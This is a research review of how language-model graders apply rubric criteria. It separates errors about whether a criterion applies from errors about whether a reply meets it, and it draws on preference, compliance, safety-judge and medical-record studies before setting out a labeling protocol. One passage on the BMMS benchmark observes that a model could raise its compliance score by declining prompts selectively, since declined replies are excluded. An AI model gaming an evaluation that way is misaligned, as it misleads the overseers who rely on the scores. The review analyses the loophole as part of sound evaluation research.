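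The experiment also can't distinguish a model that misread the condition from one that read it correctly and didn't act on it. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) separates these cases in models that choose an agent's next action, by asking them about the facts the rules depend on. The models in its main comparison answered 97% to 100% of these questions correctly, but models could still choose the wrong action. Three models chose correctly only 71% to 87% of the time even when given only the relevant facts, so they also had trouble applying the rules. A grader could likewise answer a question about the condition correctly and then give a verdict that contradicts its answer. The *AGENTIF* evaluator avoids this because the answer to the condition question determines whether the rule counts.

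### Changing the situation and keeping the request

In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) kept the instruction fixed and changed the situation. Their benchmark tests assistants that remember users' preferences. Each of its 1,227 pairs has one preference, one request and two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of the situations. For example, one user accepts only hand-poured single-origin coffee and asks what to get at a stall in a market hall. The user's wristband has plenty of credit in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other.

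The researchers tested eight models in two ways. In the selection test, the model chose from the same four replies in both situations. One reply followed the preference, two set it aside, and one answered an unrelated question. In the generation test, the model wrote its own answer. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Selected the preference when it fits | Selected it when it doesn't | Both selections right | Used it in both written answers | Both written answers right |
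|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 88.7 | 9.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 76.0 | 18.3 | 59.5 | 83.6 | 10.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 71.0 | 17.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 75.1 | 18.4 | 58.4 | 90.8 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 75.1 | 18.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 76.4 | 23.0 | 55.2 | 81.3 | 13.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 71.6 | 20.3 | 54.1 | 81.2 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 92.0 | 3.6 |

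All the models except Grok 4.6 usually changed their selection when the situation changed. When they wrote their own answers, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of pairs. This happened about as often in pairs where the same model had made both selections correctly. Claude Opus 5, for instance, selected pour-over coffee for the user with credit and house drip for the user without it. But when it wrote an answer to the user without credit, it advised skipping the urn and walking to another coffee shop later.

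DeepSeek V4 Flash graded the generation results, and Lu and colleagues didn't check its scores against human judgments. They also left out pairs in which an answer covered both possibilities without committing to one, for example by recommending one dish for eating alone and another for company. After this and other exclusions, 1,011 to 1,153 pairs per model remained. Most of the measured preference use probably wasn't a grading error, because when the researchers withheld the preference from six of the models, average use in the situations where it fits fell from between 78 and 88 on a 100-point scale to between 11 and 16.

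Selection resembles grading more closely, because a grader also chooses from a few fixed options. But a wrong selection isn't always an applicability error. In a sample of 200 pairs, two people both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations meant for it. A model that avoided this reply may have correctly judged that the preference applied but also judged the reply to be poor.

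A correct selection doesn't prove much either. When five models weren't shown the situation, they selected the preference-following reply almost equally often on both sides of a pair, so the situation drives the difference. But when they were shown the situation and not the preference, they still selected that reply 28 to 37 percentage points more often in the situations where it fits, compared with 54 to 58 points when they saw both. More than half of the gap therefore remained without the preference, probably because the replies themselves suit one situation better than the other. A grader could pass a badly built pair in the same way, by noticing which reply suits the user without reading the criterion.

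Lu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the applicability question a grader faces. They used pairs of situations, one where a preference fits and one where it doesn't, and had a classifier judge separately whether the preference was relevant and whether it should be applied. The classifier called the preference relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs, which is reasonable, because a coffee preference is relevant to any coffee order. It said to apply the preference in 87.9% of the situations where the preference fits and 25.2% of those where it doesn't, so it was right about 81% of the time. If a grader's instructions ask whether a criterion is "relevant", the grader may likewise answer yes whenever the topic matches, even if the condition is false.

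When the researchers told the models that a preference can be true without applying, Claude Opus 5 wrongly selected the preference in 3.6% of cases instead of 11.5%. But it also selected the preference less often when it did fit, in 67.6% of cases instead of 76.4%. Six of the other seven models showed the same trade-off. Warning a grader against wrongly applying criteria might likewise make it wrongly exclude more of them.

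Models may find it easier to judge whether a condition holds when someone has written it down in advance. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on professional rules with recognized exceptions. Doctors, for example, may withhold information if they judge that disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. The models' recommended actions scored an average of 95.9% for agreement with the rules. But only 27 of the 107 scenarios concern exceptions or borderline cases, so the average could hide mistakes about when an exception applies. The three models that graded the answers were among the 12 tested. If models do handle these exceptions better than the situations in Lu and colleagues' benchmark, a likely reason is that professional codes spell out when an exception holds. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, a model has to work out that an almost empty wristband rules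 out expensive coffee.

Using a rule too rarely and using it too often may have different causes. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) compares prompts in which a constraint is active with prompts that remove it. Some models represented the constraint internally but didn't use it in their decision. Others gave the constrained answer even when the constraint had been removed. A test that contains only cases where the constraint holds would miss this second error, and might rank the models that make it highest.

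### How well people agreed on the same pairs

Lu and colleagues had two people independently judge 200 pairs of situations, deciding for each situation whether the preference applied and which of the four replies were acceptable.

| Judgment | Number | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the preference applies | 400 | 99.25% | 0.985 |
| Whether a reply is acceptable | 1,580 | 87.72% | 0.728 |

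The annotators disagreed about applicability only three times but about the acceptability of a reply 194 times. Base rates don't explain the difference, since the chance agreement implied by the kappas is similar, about 0.50 for applicability and 0.55 for acceptability. The annotators chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations, but this is close to what their agreement on individual replies predicts, so it isn't separate evidence of a problem. If two people agree on each of four replies 87.72% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four about 59% of the time.

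So people can agree far better on whether something applies than on what counts as a good response to it. But the researchers built each pair around a clear contrast, and clear conditions are easier to agree on. They had also revised 112 of the 400 situations before the annotators saw them. Acceptability is also broader than fulfillment, because a reply can follow the preference and still be a poor recommendation.

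High agreement doesn't guarantee correct reference labels either. In 16 of the 200 pairs, both annotators thought that the preference applied only in the situation labeled as not calling for it. All 16 were among the 107 pairs with revised situations, so the revisions had apparently swapped which situation called for the preference. The models were tested on the original wording, so these agreement figures don't measure how many of the original labels were right.

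### Deleting, swapping or negating a grader's rule

The experiments on graders mostly change the rule, not the facts of the case. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, gave five models a rule and a scenario and asked whether the scenario complied. They used up to 200 cases from each of 20 areas of the OmniCompliance-100K dataset, including European data protection law, US health privacy law and the policies of online platforms. They kept the scenario fixed and deleted the rule, swapped it for a rule from another area, or negated it by changing "must" and "shall" to "must not" and "shall not". They could negate only the rules that contained one of these words.

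The middle columns of the table give the percentage of verdicts that changed.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Rule deleted | Rule swapped | Rule negated | Accuracy without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 13.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.0 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.9 | 6.1 | 9.5 | 8.4 | 87.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3 | 7.6 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 91.6 |
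| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 50.0 |

Llama Guard 3, a safety filter adapted to this task, labeled almost everything compliant, so we can learn little from its stable verdicts about how it used the rules. The results for the four general-purpose models are more informative. These models were right about 90% of the time with the rule and almost as often without it, and two did slightly better without it.

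An unchanged verdict shows that the model could reach it without the rule, but the model may still have used the rule when it was in the prompt. If a scenario describes a hospital selling patients' records without their permission, most people would call it a violation before seeing any law. A model may also remember the law from its training even when the rule is deleted from the prompt. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each rule, so the decisive clause may sometimes have been missing even before the deletion.

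To interpret the flips, we also need to know the correct verdict after each change. Once the rule is removed, no verdict is correct. After a swap, the correct answer will often be "not applicable", since a rule about cryptocurrency doesn't apply to a school's duties to its students. But the models could answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant". If "compliant" is used to mean "not applicable", a perfect grader would change its verdict only for the scenarios it had called non-compliant, roughly half of the cases.

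The general-purpose models changed 7.9% to 11.8% of their verdicts when the rule was swapped for one from another area. Even if every change was from "non-compliant" to "compliant", the models must have still called roughly three quarters or more of the non-compliant scenarios non-compliant. Some of these verdicts may be right, because different privacy laws can forbid the same conduct. In many of the others, the model probably found a violation of a rule that didn't cover the case.

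Sadhu and colleagues also separately examined cases where a model was right with the rule and wrong without it. There were 94 to 187 of these per general-purpose model, or 2% to 5% of the total. In these cases, swapping the rule changed 73.3% to 78.0% of the verdicts, which the researchers interpret as a sign that models do follow the rule when the answer depends on it. But they picked these cases because the verdict had already changed once, so some may be cases where the model's verdict is unstable. Pairing the original and swapped verdicts at random within each group would produce changes in 66.5% to 72.3% of cases, and only Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of change clearly above its random rate.

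How much the rule matters also depends on the material. Averaged over the three kinds of change, Llama 3.3 70B changed 8.1% of its verdicts on the main dataset, but 31.8% on a set of contract questions. In the contract questions, the "rule" was a statement about a contract, and the model had to decide whether an excerpt supported or contradicted it. Rubric criteria could fall anywhere in this range, because a grader can guess some of them without reading them (such as that a reply shouldn't be rude) but not others (such as that it must give exactly three examples).

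### Changing the standard or the requirement

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found much larger effects from changing how strict a policy was. Their graders read records of AI agents' actions and judged whether each was safe under a written policy. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, four smaller graders changed 32.0% to 70.5% of their verdicts, and the larger GPT-5.6-sol changed 59.0%. Almost every change was from unsafe to safe, which is the correct direction for a more lenient policy.

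These graders clearly took the policy into account. However, the researchers deliberately filled half of their main sample with ambiguous records, on which strict and lenient human labels disagreed, although only about 10% of the source dataset is ambiguous. Verdict changes should therefore be common in this sample, and their direction doesn't show whether the right verdicts changed.

Weng and colleagues also ran each grader several times with an identical prompt to see how often its verdict changed. GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts differed in 6.8% of comparisons, and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 0.7%. When the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning, GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed only 1.1 percentage points more often than it did with identical prompts. Without the repeated runs, it would have looked like the grader most sensitive to wording. Its 6.8% noise level is also about as large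 as the 5% to 8% of verdicts that changed when Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule, though the two studies used different models and noise levels vary widely.

One of the rewordings, which directly concerns applicability, moved the exceptions that state when a prohibition doesn't hold from the individual rules to a separate section at the start of the policy. Three annotators confirmed that the meaning was the same. After subtracting the noise, the move changed 6.4% of verdicts for Claude Haiku 4.5, 6.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 9.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.6-sol showed no increase over its noise. The position of a condition can therefore affect smaller graders even when its content stays the same, so a test that rewrites a condition should keep it in the same place.

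*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) changed the requirement instead. The grader was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and by now old model, and the criteria came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. In one experiment, the conversation and criterion stayed fixed while another model wrote one reply that satisfied the criterion and one that violated it. The grader judged both replies correctly in 37.7% of 493 pairs, got both backwards in 17.8%, and gave both the same verdict in the rest. Because only the reply changed within each pair, most of the grader's mistakes are probably fulfillment errors, although some replies may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

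Another experiment kept the reply fixed and reversed the criterion, so that a requirement to do something became a requirement not to do it. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another. It was "violated" both times in 82.4% and 64.7% of cases, respectively.

Bagaria and colleagues treat every unchanged verdict as a failure to follow the criterion. That is right if the criterion applies, since a reply can't violate both a requirement to warn and a requirement not to warn. But reversing the requirement doesn't change the condition. For the runner who takes no medicine, neither the medicine criterion nor a version that forbids the warning applies, so the correct verdict is "not applicable" both times. A grader that has to choose between "satisfied" and "violated" might answer "violated" both times, and the experiment would count this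 applicability error as insensitivity to the requirement.

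## Agreement among graders on relevance and on fulfillment

Two graders can agree that a reply contains no warning about drug interactions and still disagree about whether the user's vitamin D tablets called for one. If graders disagree more about relevance than about fulfillment, rubric writers should spend most of their effort on specifying when each criterion applies. The results so far are mixed. In CHARM-100, the grader's kappa for applicability was only 0.41, partly because N/A was rare. But the annotators of Lu and colleagues' pairs agreed almost perfectly on whether a preference applied, and much less on which replies were acceptable.

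Health researchers have long scored medical care against conditional criteria, and some of their studies separately report how well graders agree on whether a criterion applies and how well they agree on whether the care met it.

### Nurses reviewing medical records

Health researchers call such a criterion a quality indicator. *The quality of care for adults with epilepsy* gives one example: if a patient starts treatment for epilepsy, then the patient should take a single drug. Reviewers check the "if" part first and the "then" part second. A patient who meets the condition is eligible, and care that meets the requirement is adherent.

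For *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), McGlynn, Asch and colleagues had 20 trained nurses review the records of 6,712 adults, and scored the care against 439 indicators. The researchers divided the number of times patients received recommended care by the number of times they were eligible for it, which is M/A again, and got 54.9%. They had the records of a random 4% of patients reviewed again. The average kappa was 0.83 for whether a patient had a given illness, 0.76 for whether the patient was eligible for an indicator, and 0.80 for scoring the indicator.

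The Australian CareTrack studies took a similar approach. *The quality of preventive care for pre-school aged children* (Wiles, de Wet and colleagues, 2019) reports kappas for the whole children's program and for preventive care alone, which includes weighing, eye examinations and vaccinations. *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2024) reports kappas for care homes. The nurses in both studies judged mock records, which the children's study used because the clinics were up to 3,000 km apart.

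| Records | Kappa for eligibility | Kappa for adherence |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Australian children, whole program | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Australian children, preventive care | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Australian care homes | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Agreement on the condition was lower in two rows and higher in the other two. The differences are only 0.04 or 0.05 except in preventive care, where the gap is large but uncertain because the 95% intervals (0.41 to 0.57 for eligibility and 0.51 to 0.86 for adherence) overlap. So these studies give little reason to think that people generally agree less about relevance than about fulfillment.

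In the US figures, agreement seems to fall as a condition gets longer. One indicator concerns patients who have heart failure and whose heart pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat. Two nurses may agree that a patient has heart failure but disagree about whether the percentage is below 40. If they agree on each fact 95% of the time and their disagreements are independent, they agree on both about 90% of the time.

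McGlynn and colleagues specified in advance which combination of recorded facts made a patient eligible, so the nurses' kappa of 0.76 mostly reflects disagreement about what the records contained. A language model grading a one-sentence criterion has a harder job in one respect, because it also has to decide what the condition means.

Wiles and colleagues also screened the CareTrack criteria before any nurse used them, reducing 71 recommendations to 24, partly by dropping those that used "may", "consider" or "could". These words weaken the requirement without changing the condition, as in "doctors may consider an eye test for children aged two". Dropping these recommendations probably raised agreement on adherence more than agreement on eligibility. With unscreened guidelines, agreement on eligibility might have exceeded agreement on adherence by more.

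The choice of cases can also make agreement on adherence look higher. In *Selecting process quality indicators for the integrated care of vulnerable older adults*, a study of dementia care, the kappa for met and unmet covers only indicators that both nurses considered applicable. This excludes every case where the nurses disagreed about whether an indicator applied, and those cases may also be harder to score, as they seemed to be in CHARM-100.

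### Can a rule ever bind an assistant?

The medicine criterion doesn't apply to the runner, but it does apply to other users. Some rules are irrelevant to every conversation because only a company can comply with them, for instance by keeping records or setting up a committee. Anyone who builds a rubric from regulations has to remove these rules first.

In *BMMS*, three models from three providers judged whether each of 1,003 obligations from 11 documents was binding, meaning that an assistant could comply with it or violate it in a single reply or tool call. The documents included OpenAI's and Anthropic's published specifications for their own models, financial regulations and part of the EU AI Act. At least two of the models accepted 489 obligations, and all three accepted 309, so they split on at least 180. Their kappa (in the version for three raters) was at most about 0.76, and it was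 that high only if all three rejected the other 514.

A human expert then judged 60 of the obligations without knowing the models' verdicts. The expert considered 23 of the 30 accepted obligations binding (76.7%), and 11 of the 30 rejected ones (36.7%). The expert and the models therefore agreed on 42 of the 60, for a kappa of 0.40.

| Source of the obligation | Accepted by the models, binding according to the expert | Rejected by the models, binding according to the expert |
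|---|---|---|
| AI companies' specifications | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) |
| Conduct regulation | 4 of 6 (66.7%) | 0 of 2 |
| Analytical guidance | 2 of 4 (50.0%) | 0 of 6 |
| Statutes and acceptable-use policies | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |

Precision (the share of accepted obligations that the expert also accepted) was 94.4% for company specifications and 50.0% for analytical guidance, although the second figure is based on four items. Overall agreement was about the same for company specifications (25 of 36) as for everything else (17 of 24), but the types of error differed. If the expert is right, 10 of the 11 errors on company specifications excluded an obligation that binds an assistant, while 6 of the 7 errors elsewhere included one that doesn't.

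Article 50 of the AI Act shows why regulations are difficult to classify. It requires providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. Readers will conclude that the rule binds the assistant if they focus on the act of telling people, or the company if they focus on who has the duty. The models accepted only 39.3% of the obligations in Article 50, below the 60% to 90% that the researchers had predicted.

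Since there was only one expert, the kappa of 0.40 could reflect mistakes by the models, mistakes by the expert or a question that has no clear answer. The 95% interval is also wide, from roughly 0.17 to 0.63, because there were only sixty items.

### Replacing the grader

The same study measured how much compliance scores depend on the grader. The researchers wrote four prompts for each rule and collected replies from several models. Claude Opus 4.5 marked each reply as compliant, marginal, a violation or NA, and the researchers converted the verdicts into a score from 0 to 1. They then had two other graders mark some of the same replies.

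Replacing the original grader with Gemini 3.7 Flash raised the scores by 0.037 on average, and replacing it with GPT-5.4 lowered them by 0.098. The three graders' scores for Gemma 2 9B, a small model, differed by up to 0.216. On a sample of 40 prompts that tested strict rules in OpenAI's own specification, GPT-4o broke the rule in 14, 9 or 17 cases, depending on the grader. However, the two replacement graders ranked the seven models identically, and their ranking differed from the original grader's only in the order of two models whose scores were 0.02 apart.

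The replacement graders agreed with the original grader on 82% to 85% of replies from the two Claude models, but on only 64% of replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute the gap to weaker models writing more borderline replies. Disagreement over borderline replies would be about fulfillment, but the published figures don't separate it from disagreement about whether a criterion is NA.

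A stable ranking also doesn't prove that the graders agree about conditions. All the models answered the same prompts, so a grader that misreads the condition in a prompt is likely to make the same mistake for every model. This shifts the models' scores in the same direction, often by similar amounts, so the ranking can stay the same.

The grader marked a reply NA when it didn't test the rule, for instance because the model declined to engage with the prompt. The score excludes these replies, so a model could raise its score by declining selectively. On the OpenAI specification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 4.6% of prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 3.7% and GPT-4o declined 3.3%. Counting all of these as violations lowers their scores by 2.9, 2.1 and 1.3 points respectively. Sonnet's 12.8-point lead over GPT-4o shrinks by 1.6 points, and the ranking stays the same. These drops are smaller than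 the average effect of replacing the grader.

They are also probably overestimates, because declining to answer isn't always a violation. A model that declines breaks a rule to disclose a risk but complies with a rule against giving legal advice. Declining also doesn't make a condition about the user false.

### Missing facts about the user

Physicians who grade chatbots' replies seem to agree less than nurses who review records. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Most of the 29,511 cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. About 77% of the verdicts were "met", so chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or 0.65, and kappa is roughly 0.36. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The physicians could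 choose only met or unmet, so some of their disagreements may have been about whether the criterion applied.

In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas used these tags to find out when physicians disagree.

| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
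| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds that physicians would disagree were 2.55 times as high when context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, but genuine medical ambiguity made no measurable difference. A second set of tags, which recorded only whether a prompt gave enough context, showed the same pattern. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of the cases without enough context and 25.8% of the others.

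Borgohain and Mariathas point out that the uncertainty tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but the table implies a larger practical effect. If cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing split physicians as often as cases without uncertainty, the overall disagreement rate would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, a drop of almost a third. This calculation assumes that the missing information causes the disagreement. The tags still predict individual splits poorly, because physicians agree on 72% of the cases with missing context or ambiguous phrasing.

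When facts are missing, graders can disagree about whether a criterion applies or about whether the reply fulfills it. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe for her and says nothing else about herself, and the criterion is "If the user has a raised risk of bleeding, the reply recommends seeing a doctor first." One physician may assume she is healthy and another that she might not be, so they disagree about applicability. If the criterion is instead "The reply asks for the information it needs", both will think it applies, but they may disagree about whether one question about her age is enough. The HealthBench verdicts don't distinguish these two kinds of disagreement, so we can't attribute the higher rate of disagreement to applicability alone.

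Record reviewers deal with missing facts in two ways. In *Guideline adherence in the management of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in children*, part of the CareTrack children's program, Ellis, Blakely and colleagues (2021) told nurse reviewers to rely only on the record and make no assumptions. McGlynn and colleagues interviewed the patients and used their answers to refine eligibility or scoring for 22 indicators, for example by using reported symptoms to identify moderate or severe asthma.

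The instruction makes reviewers consistent but not necessarily correct. If a doctor forgot to write down a symptom, every nurse will wrongly agree that the patient isn't eligible. An interview can supply the missing symptom. A rubric grader usually can't interview anyone, but a rubric writer can make the condition depend on the conversation. For example, if the condition is "if the user says they take a medicine" rather than "if the user takes a medicine", the grader can decide whether it applies without knowing what the user takes.

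### Vague conditions and unstated conventions

A vague condition causes disagreement only in some conversations, such as the one about vitamin D tablets. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement among physicians. If certain criteria were vague in every conversation, physicians would disagree mainly on those, and the choice of criterion would explain more. Physicians disagreed slightly more often on criteria whose wording calls for a value judgment, but wording and length together explained about 1% of the variation.

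Most of the variation in the verdicts (81.8%) came from neither the criterion nor the physician. Vague conditions would produce this pattern, because how hard a condition is to judge depends on the combination of criterion and conversation. But so would vague requirements, or physicians who change their minds from one day to the next. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from physicians changing their minds.

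Graders can also agree that a condition is false but give different verdicts if nobody has told them how to grade that case. This happened with the chatbot replies that had no fact to use. People marked them as met, while most of the graders marked them as unmet.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has a similar gap in its test of whether 16 models follow the specifications published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The judges were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and they could answer only true or false. One of OpenAI's rules is that a refusal should typically be a single sentence and never preachy. If a model answers the request instead of refusing, this rule doesn't apply, but two judges could agree on that and still choose different labels.

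The three judges' average scores were close to those from each developer's own model, but averages can match even when judges disagree about individual replies. Telling judges how to mark a rule whose condition is false would raise their agreement on met and unmet without changing their opinions about when the rule applies.

### What the author of a rule meant

Rules often leave something for the reader to infer. Under OpenAI's specification, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm in a dangerous situation. It should also avoid advice that could cause immediate physical harm if wrong, and offer a disclaimer and generic advice instead. In one of Ahmed and colleagues' examples, several models explained how to perform CPR, and the judges marked them non-compliant. The researchers think the judges applied the rule literally and missed its intent, since CPR could have prevented the harm.

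Comparing the judges with one another wouldn't reveal this problem, because they can all agree on a literal reading that most people would reject. Adding more model judges may only make a wrong verdict look more reliable. This example concerns fulfillment, because the emergency clearly existed, but the same problem can affect applicability. A grader could decide that a rule about "dangerous situations" doesn't cover a user who calmly mentions chest pain, although the rule's author would surely have included him.

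In *BMMS*, inferring intent did affect judgments of relevance. Company specifications often describe an assistant's behavior instead of commanding it. In the second of two rounds, the expert classified 30 passages by their form. Ten were descriptions, and the expert considered five of them binding because an assistant can act contrary to a description. Of the 15 passages phrased as obligations, four didn't bind an assistant. *BMMS* attributes the models' many wrong exclusions from company specifications to this descriptive style. A rubric writer could reduce the problem by rewriting each description as an instruction, but rewriting also has risks.

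### Qualifiers lost in rewriting

To build its test, *BMMS* condensed each passage into a short rule. The expert found 53 of the 56 short rules faithful to the original (94.6%), but according to the expert's notes, several of those 53 had lost a qualifier. One prohibition had lost its exception for cases where compliance would itself enable a more severe harm. A rule about instructions from other AI agents had lost the clause saying that the assistant doesn't have to follow them and should use context to decide.

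This can make graders disagree as well as inflate the number of violations. Each grader in the study received both the short rule and the original passage. If a reply relied on an exception found only in the passage, one grader might follow the short rule and mark a violation, while another might follow the passage and mark the reply compliant. Both would have understood the reply correctly. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened, but it is plausible because just moving exceptions to another part of a policy changed some verdicts in Weng and colleagues' experiments.

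The effect could also go unnoticed, because graders who see only the short rule have less to disagree about and may agree with one another more than if they saw the original passage. Shortening "If the user takes a medicine that affects bleeding, unless a doctor has already approved the combination" to "If the user takes a medicine" makes the condition easier to check but wrong for some users. High agreement on a rewritten rule is therefore weak evidence that the graders are applying the original one.

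### Rare labels and badly worded questions

A skeptic could argue that relevance is no harder to judge than fulfillment, and that kappas for relevance are sometimes low because "not applicable" is a rare label or because researchers worded the question badly.

The preventive care result, which has the largest gap in the record reviews, fits the first explanation well. The software used the children's ages to rule out 94.9% of the possible checks. Of the 6,707 that remained, only 871, or 13%, did not apply. If the nurses' mock records had the same mix, chance agreement was 0.87² + 0.13² = 0.774, and a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to raw agreement of about 88%. With equal numbers of eligible and ineligible cases, the same raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.77, almost exactly the figure for the whole children's program.

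Kappa can be near zero even when assessments hardly ever disagree. Ueda, Sado and colleagues (2020), in *Applicability of care quality indicators for women with low-risk pregnancies*, had reviewers assess 40 Japanese maternity records more than once. They reported the share of "yes" verdicts that the other assessment matched, and the same share for "no" verdicts. For one indicator with a poor kappa, the share was 0.00 for "yes" and 0.97 for "no". If the figures cover all 40 records, the assessments differed on only two.

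But rare labels don't explain every poor kappa in that study. For another indicator, the shares were 0.68 and 0.61, meaning the reviewers often disagreed about both labels. The study doesn't separate eligibility from adherence, so it shows how kappa behaves but not which judgment is harder.

Some researchers use an adjusted kappa to avoid the penalty for rare labels, as in *Construction and pilot test of a set of indicators*, a study of a childbirth checklist. With two labels, the adjusted value is 2pₒ − 1, so it depends only on raw agreement. CHARM-100's applicability and factual accuracy would both score 0.74. But the adjusted value doesn't measure whether graders can detect a rare label, so a grader that never chose N/A would score 0.82 on applicability, higher than the grader that tried to recognize it.

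There is also evidence for the second explanation. In the first round of the *BMMS* expert review, one question covered both whether a passage was an obligation at all and whether the short rule stated it faithfully. The researchers noticed this and separated the two issues for the second round. The high agreement on Lu and colleagues' clearly contrasted pairs also supports this explanation.

Neither explanation easily accounts for the kappa of 0.40 between the *BMMS* expert and the models. Both labels were common, and both rounds used the same question about whether an obligation can bind an assistant, which the researchers describe as unambiguous. The result covers 60 obligations and one expert, so it can't establish a general gap, but it shows that low agreement on relevance isn't always an artifact of the base rate.

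A rare label can produce a low kappa even when graders disagree about only two cases in 40, and those two cases barely affect an average score. A badly worded condition, by contrast, causes real disagreements that keep changing scores until someone rewrites the condition.

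## Designing a test that measures the two errors separately

Few existing test sets have enough reliable "not applicable" labels to estimate error rates, so a team that relies on a grader will usually have to build its own.

### Choosing the cases

Each case pairs one reply with one criterion. Before choosing cases, the team splits every conditional criterion into two questions, one about the condition and one about the requirement, as the *AGENTIF* evaluator does. The team also records whether the user's message, the operator's instructions or the reply itself determines whether the condition holds.

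The wrong application rate is a share of the cases where the criterion doesn't apply, and the wrong exclusion rate is a share of the cases where it does, so the test needs plenty of both. Estimating a rate near 25% to within 10 percentage points takes about 72 cases of the relevant kind. If the criterion is inapplicable in only one case out of ten, a simple random sample needs about 720 cases to include 72 inapplicable ones.

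A team can label fewer cases by sorting them by the grader's verdict on applicability and sampling more heavily from the rarer pile, but it then has to weight the results. Suppose a grader marks 100 of 1,000 cases not applicable, but the criterion applies in 30 of them. Among the 900 cases that the grader treats as applicable, the criterion doesn't apply in 30. The team labels all 100 cases in the first pile and a random tenth of the second, where it finds 87 applicable cases and 3 inapplicable ones. Without weights, the grader seems to have wrongly excluded 30 of 117 applicable cases (26%) and wrongly applied the criterion in 3 of 73 inapplicable cases (4%). Counting each case from the second pile ten times gives the true rates, which are 30 of 900 (3%) and 30 of 100 (30%). The 30% depends on only three observed errors, though, so a real test would need a larger sample from the second pile.

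The cases to label have to be chosen at random from each pile. Choosing cases because users complained about them would skew the sample, and collecting more labels this way would not fix that. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) estimated users' average satisfaction from samples that slightly over-represented rejected responses. The bias persisted as the number of labels grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

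The team should also use many conversations with few replies each. If 40 conversations supply five replies each and the condition is about the user's message, the test has 200 cases but only 40 messages on which to judge the condition. The usual adjustment divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of replies per conversation and ρ is the correlation between the grader's errors within a conversation. With a ρ of 0.8, the 200 cases provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

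### Labeling in two passes

1. Annotators read the criterion and everything that came before the reply, then choose "applies", "does not apply" or "cannot tell". If the condition depends on the reply, they read the reply as well but still answer this question by itself.
2. For each case labeled as applicable, annotators read the reply and choose "met", "unmet" or "cannot tell".
3. In both passes, at least two people label every case independently, without seeing the grader's verdicts. A third person settles any disagreements, and the team keeps all the original labels.
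4. The grader gets the same definitions as the annotators and reports applicability and fulfillment in separate fields.

Hiding the reply in the first pass keeps it from influencing the applicability label. It also saves work, because one label covers every reply to the same message.

The team should count "cannot tell" cases separately and leave them out of the error rates for the other labels, because missing evidence doesn't make a condition false. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports that language models under-use verdicts that commit to neither side, even when their instructions allow them, so the team should also compare how often the grader and the annotators choose "cannot tell".

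The original labels show whether people found the same cases difficult. Suppose the grader wrongly applies criteria in 25% of the relevant cases overall, but in only 10% of those where the annotators agreed from the start. Many of its errors then concern conditions that people also find unclear, so rewriting those conditions will probably help more than replacing the grader.

Agreement among several models is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the parts of rubrics on which five graders disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for several raters. The graders' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. A rewrite can lead all the graders to the same interpretation even when the annotators had a different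 one in mind.

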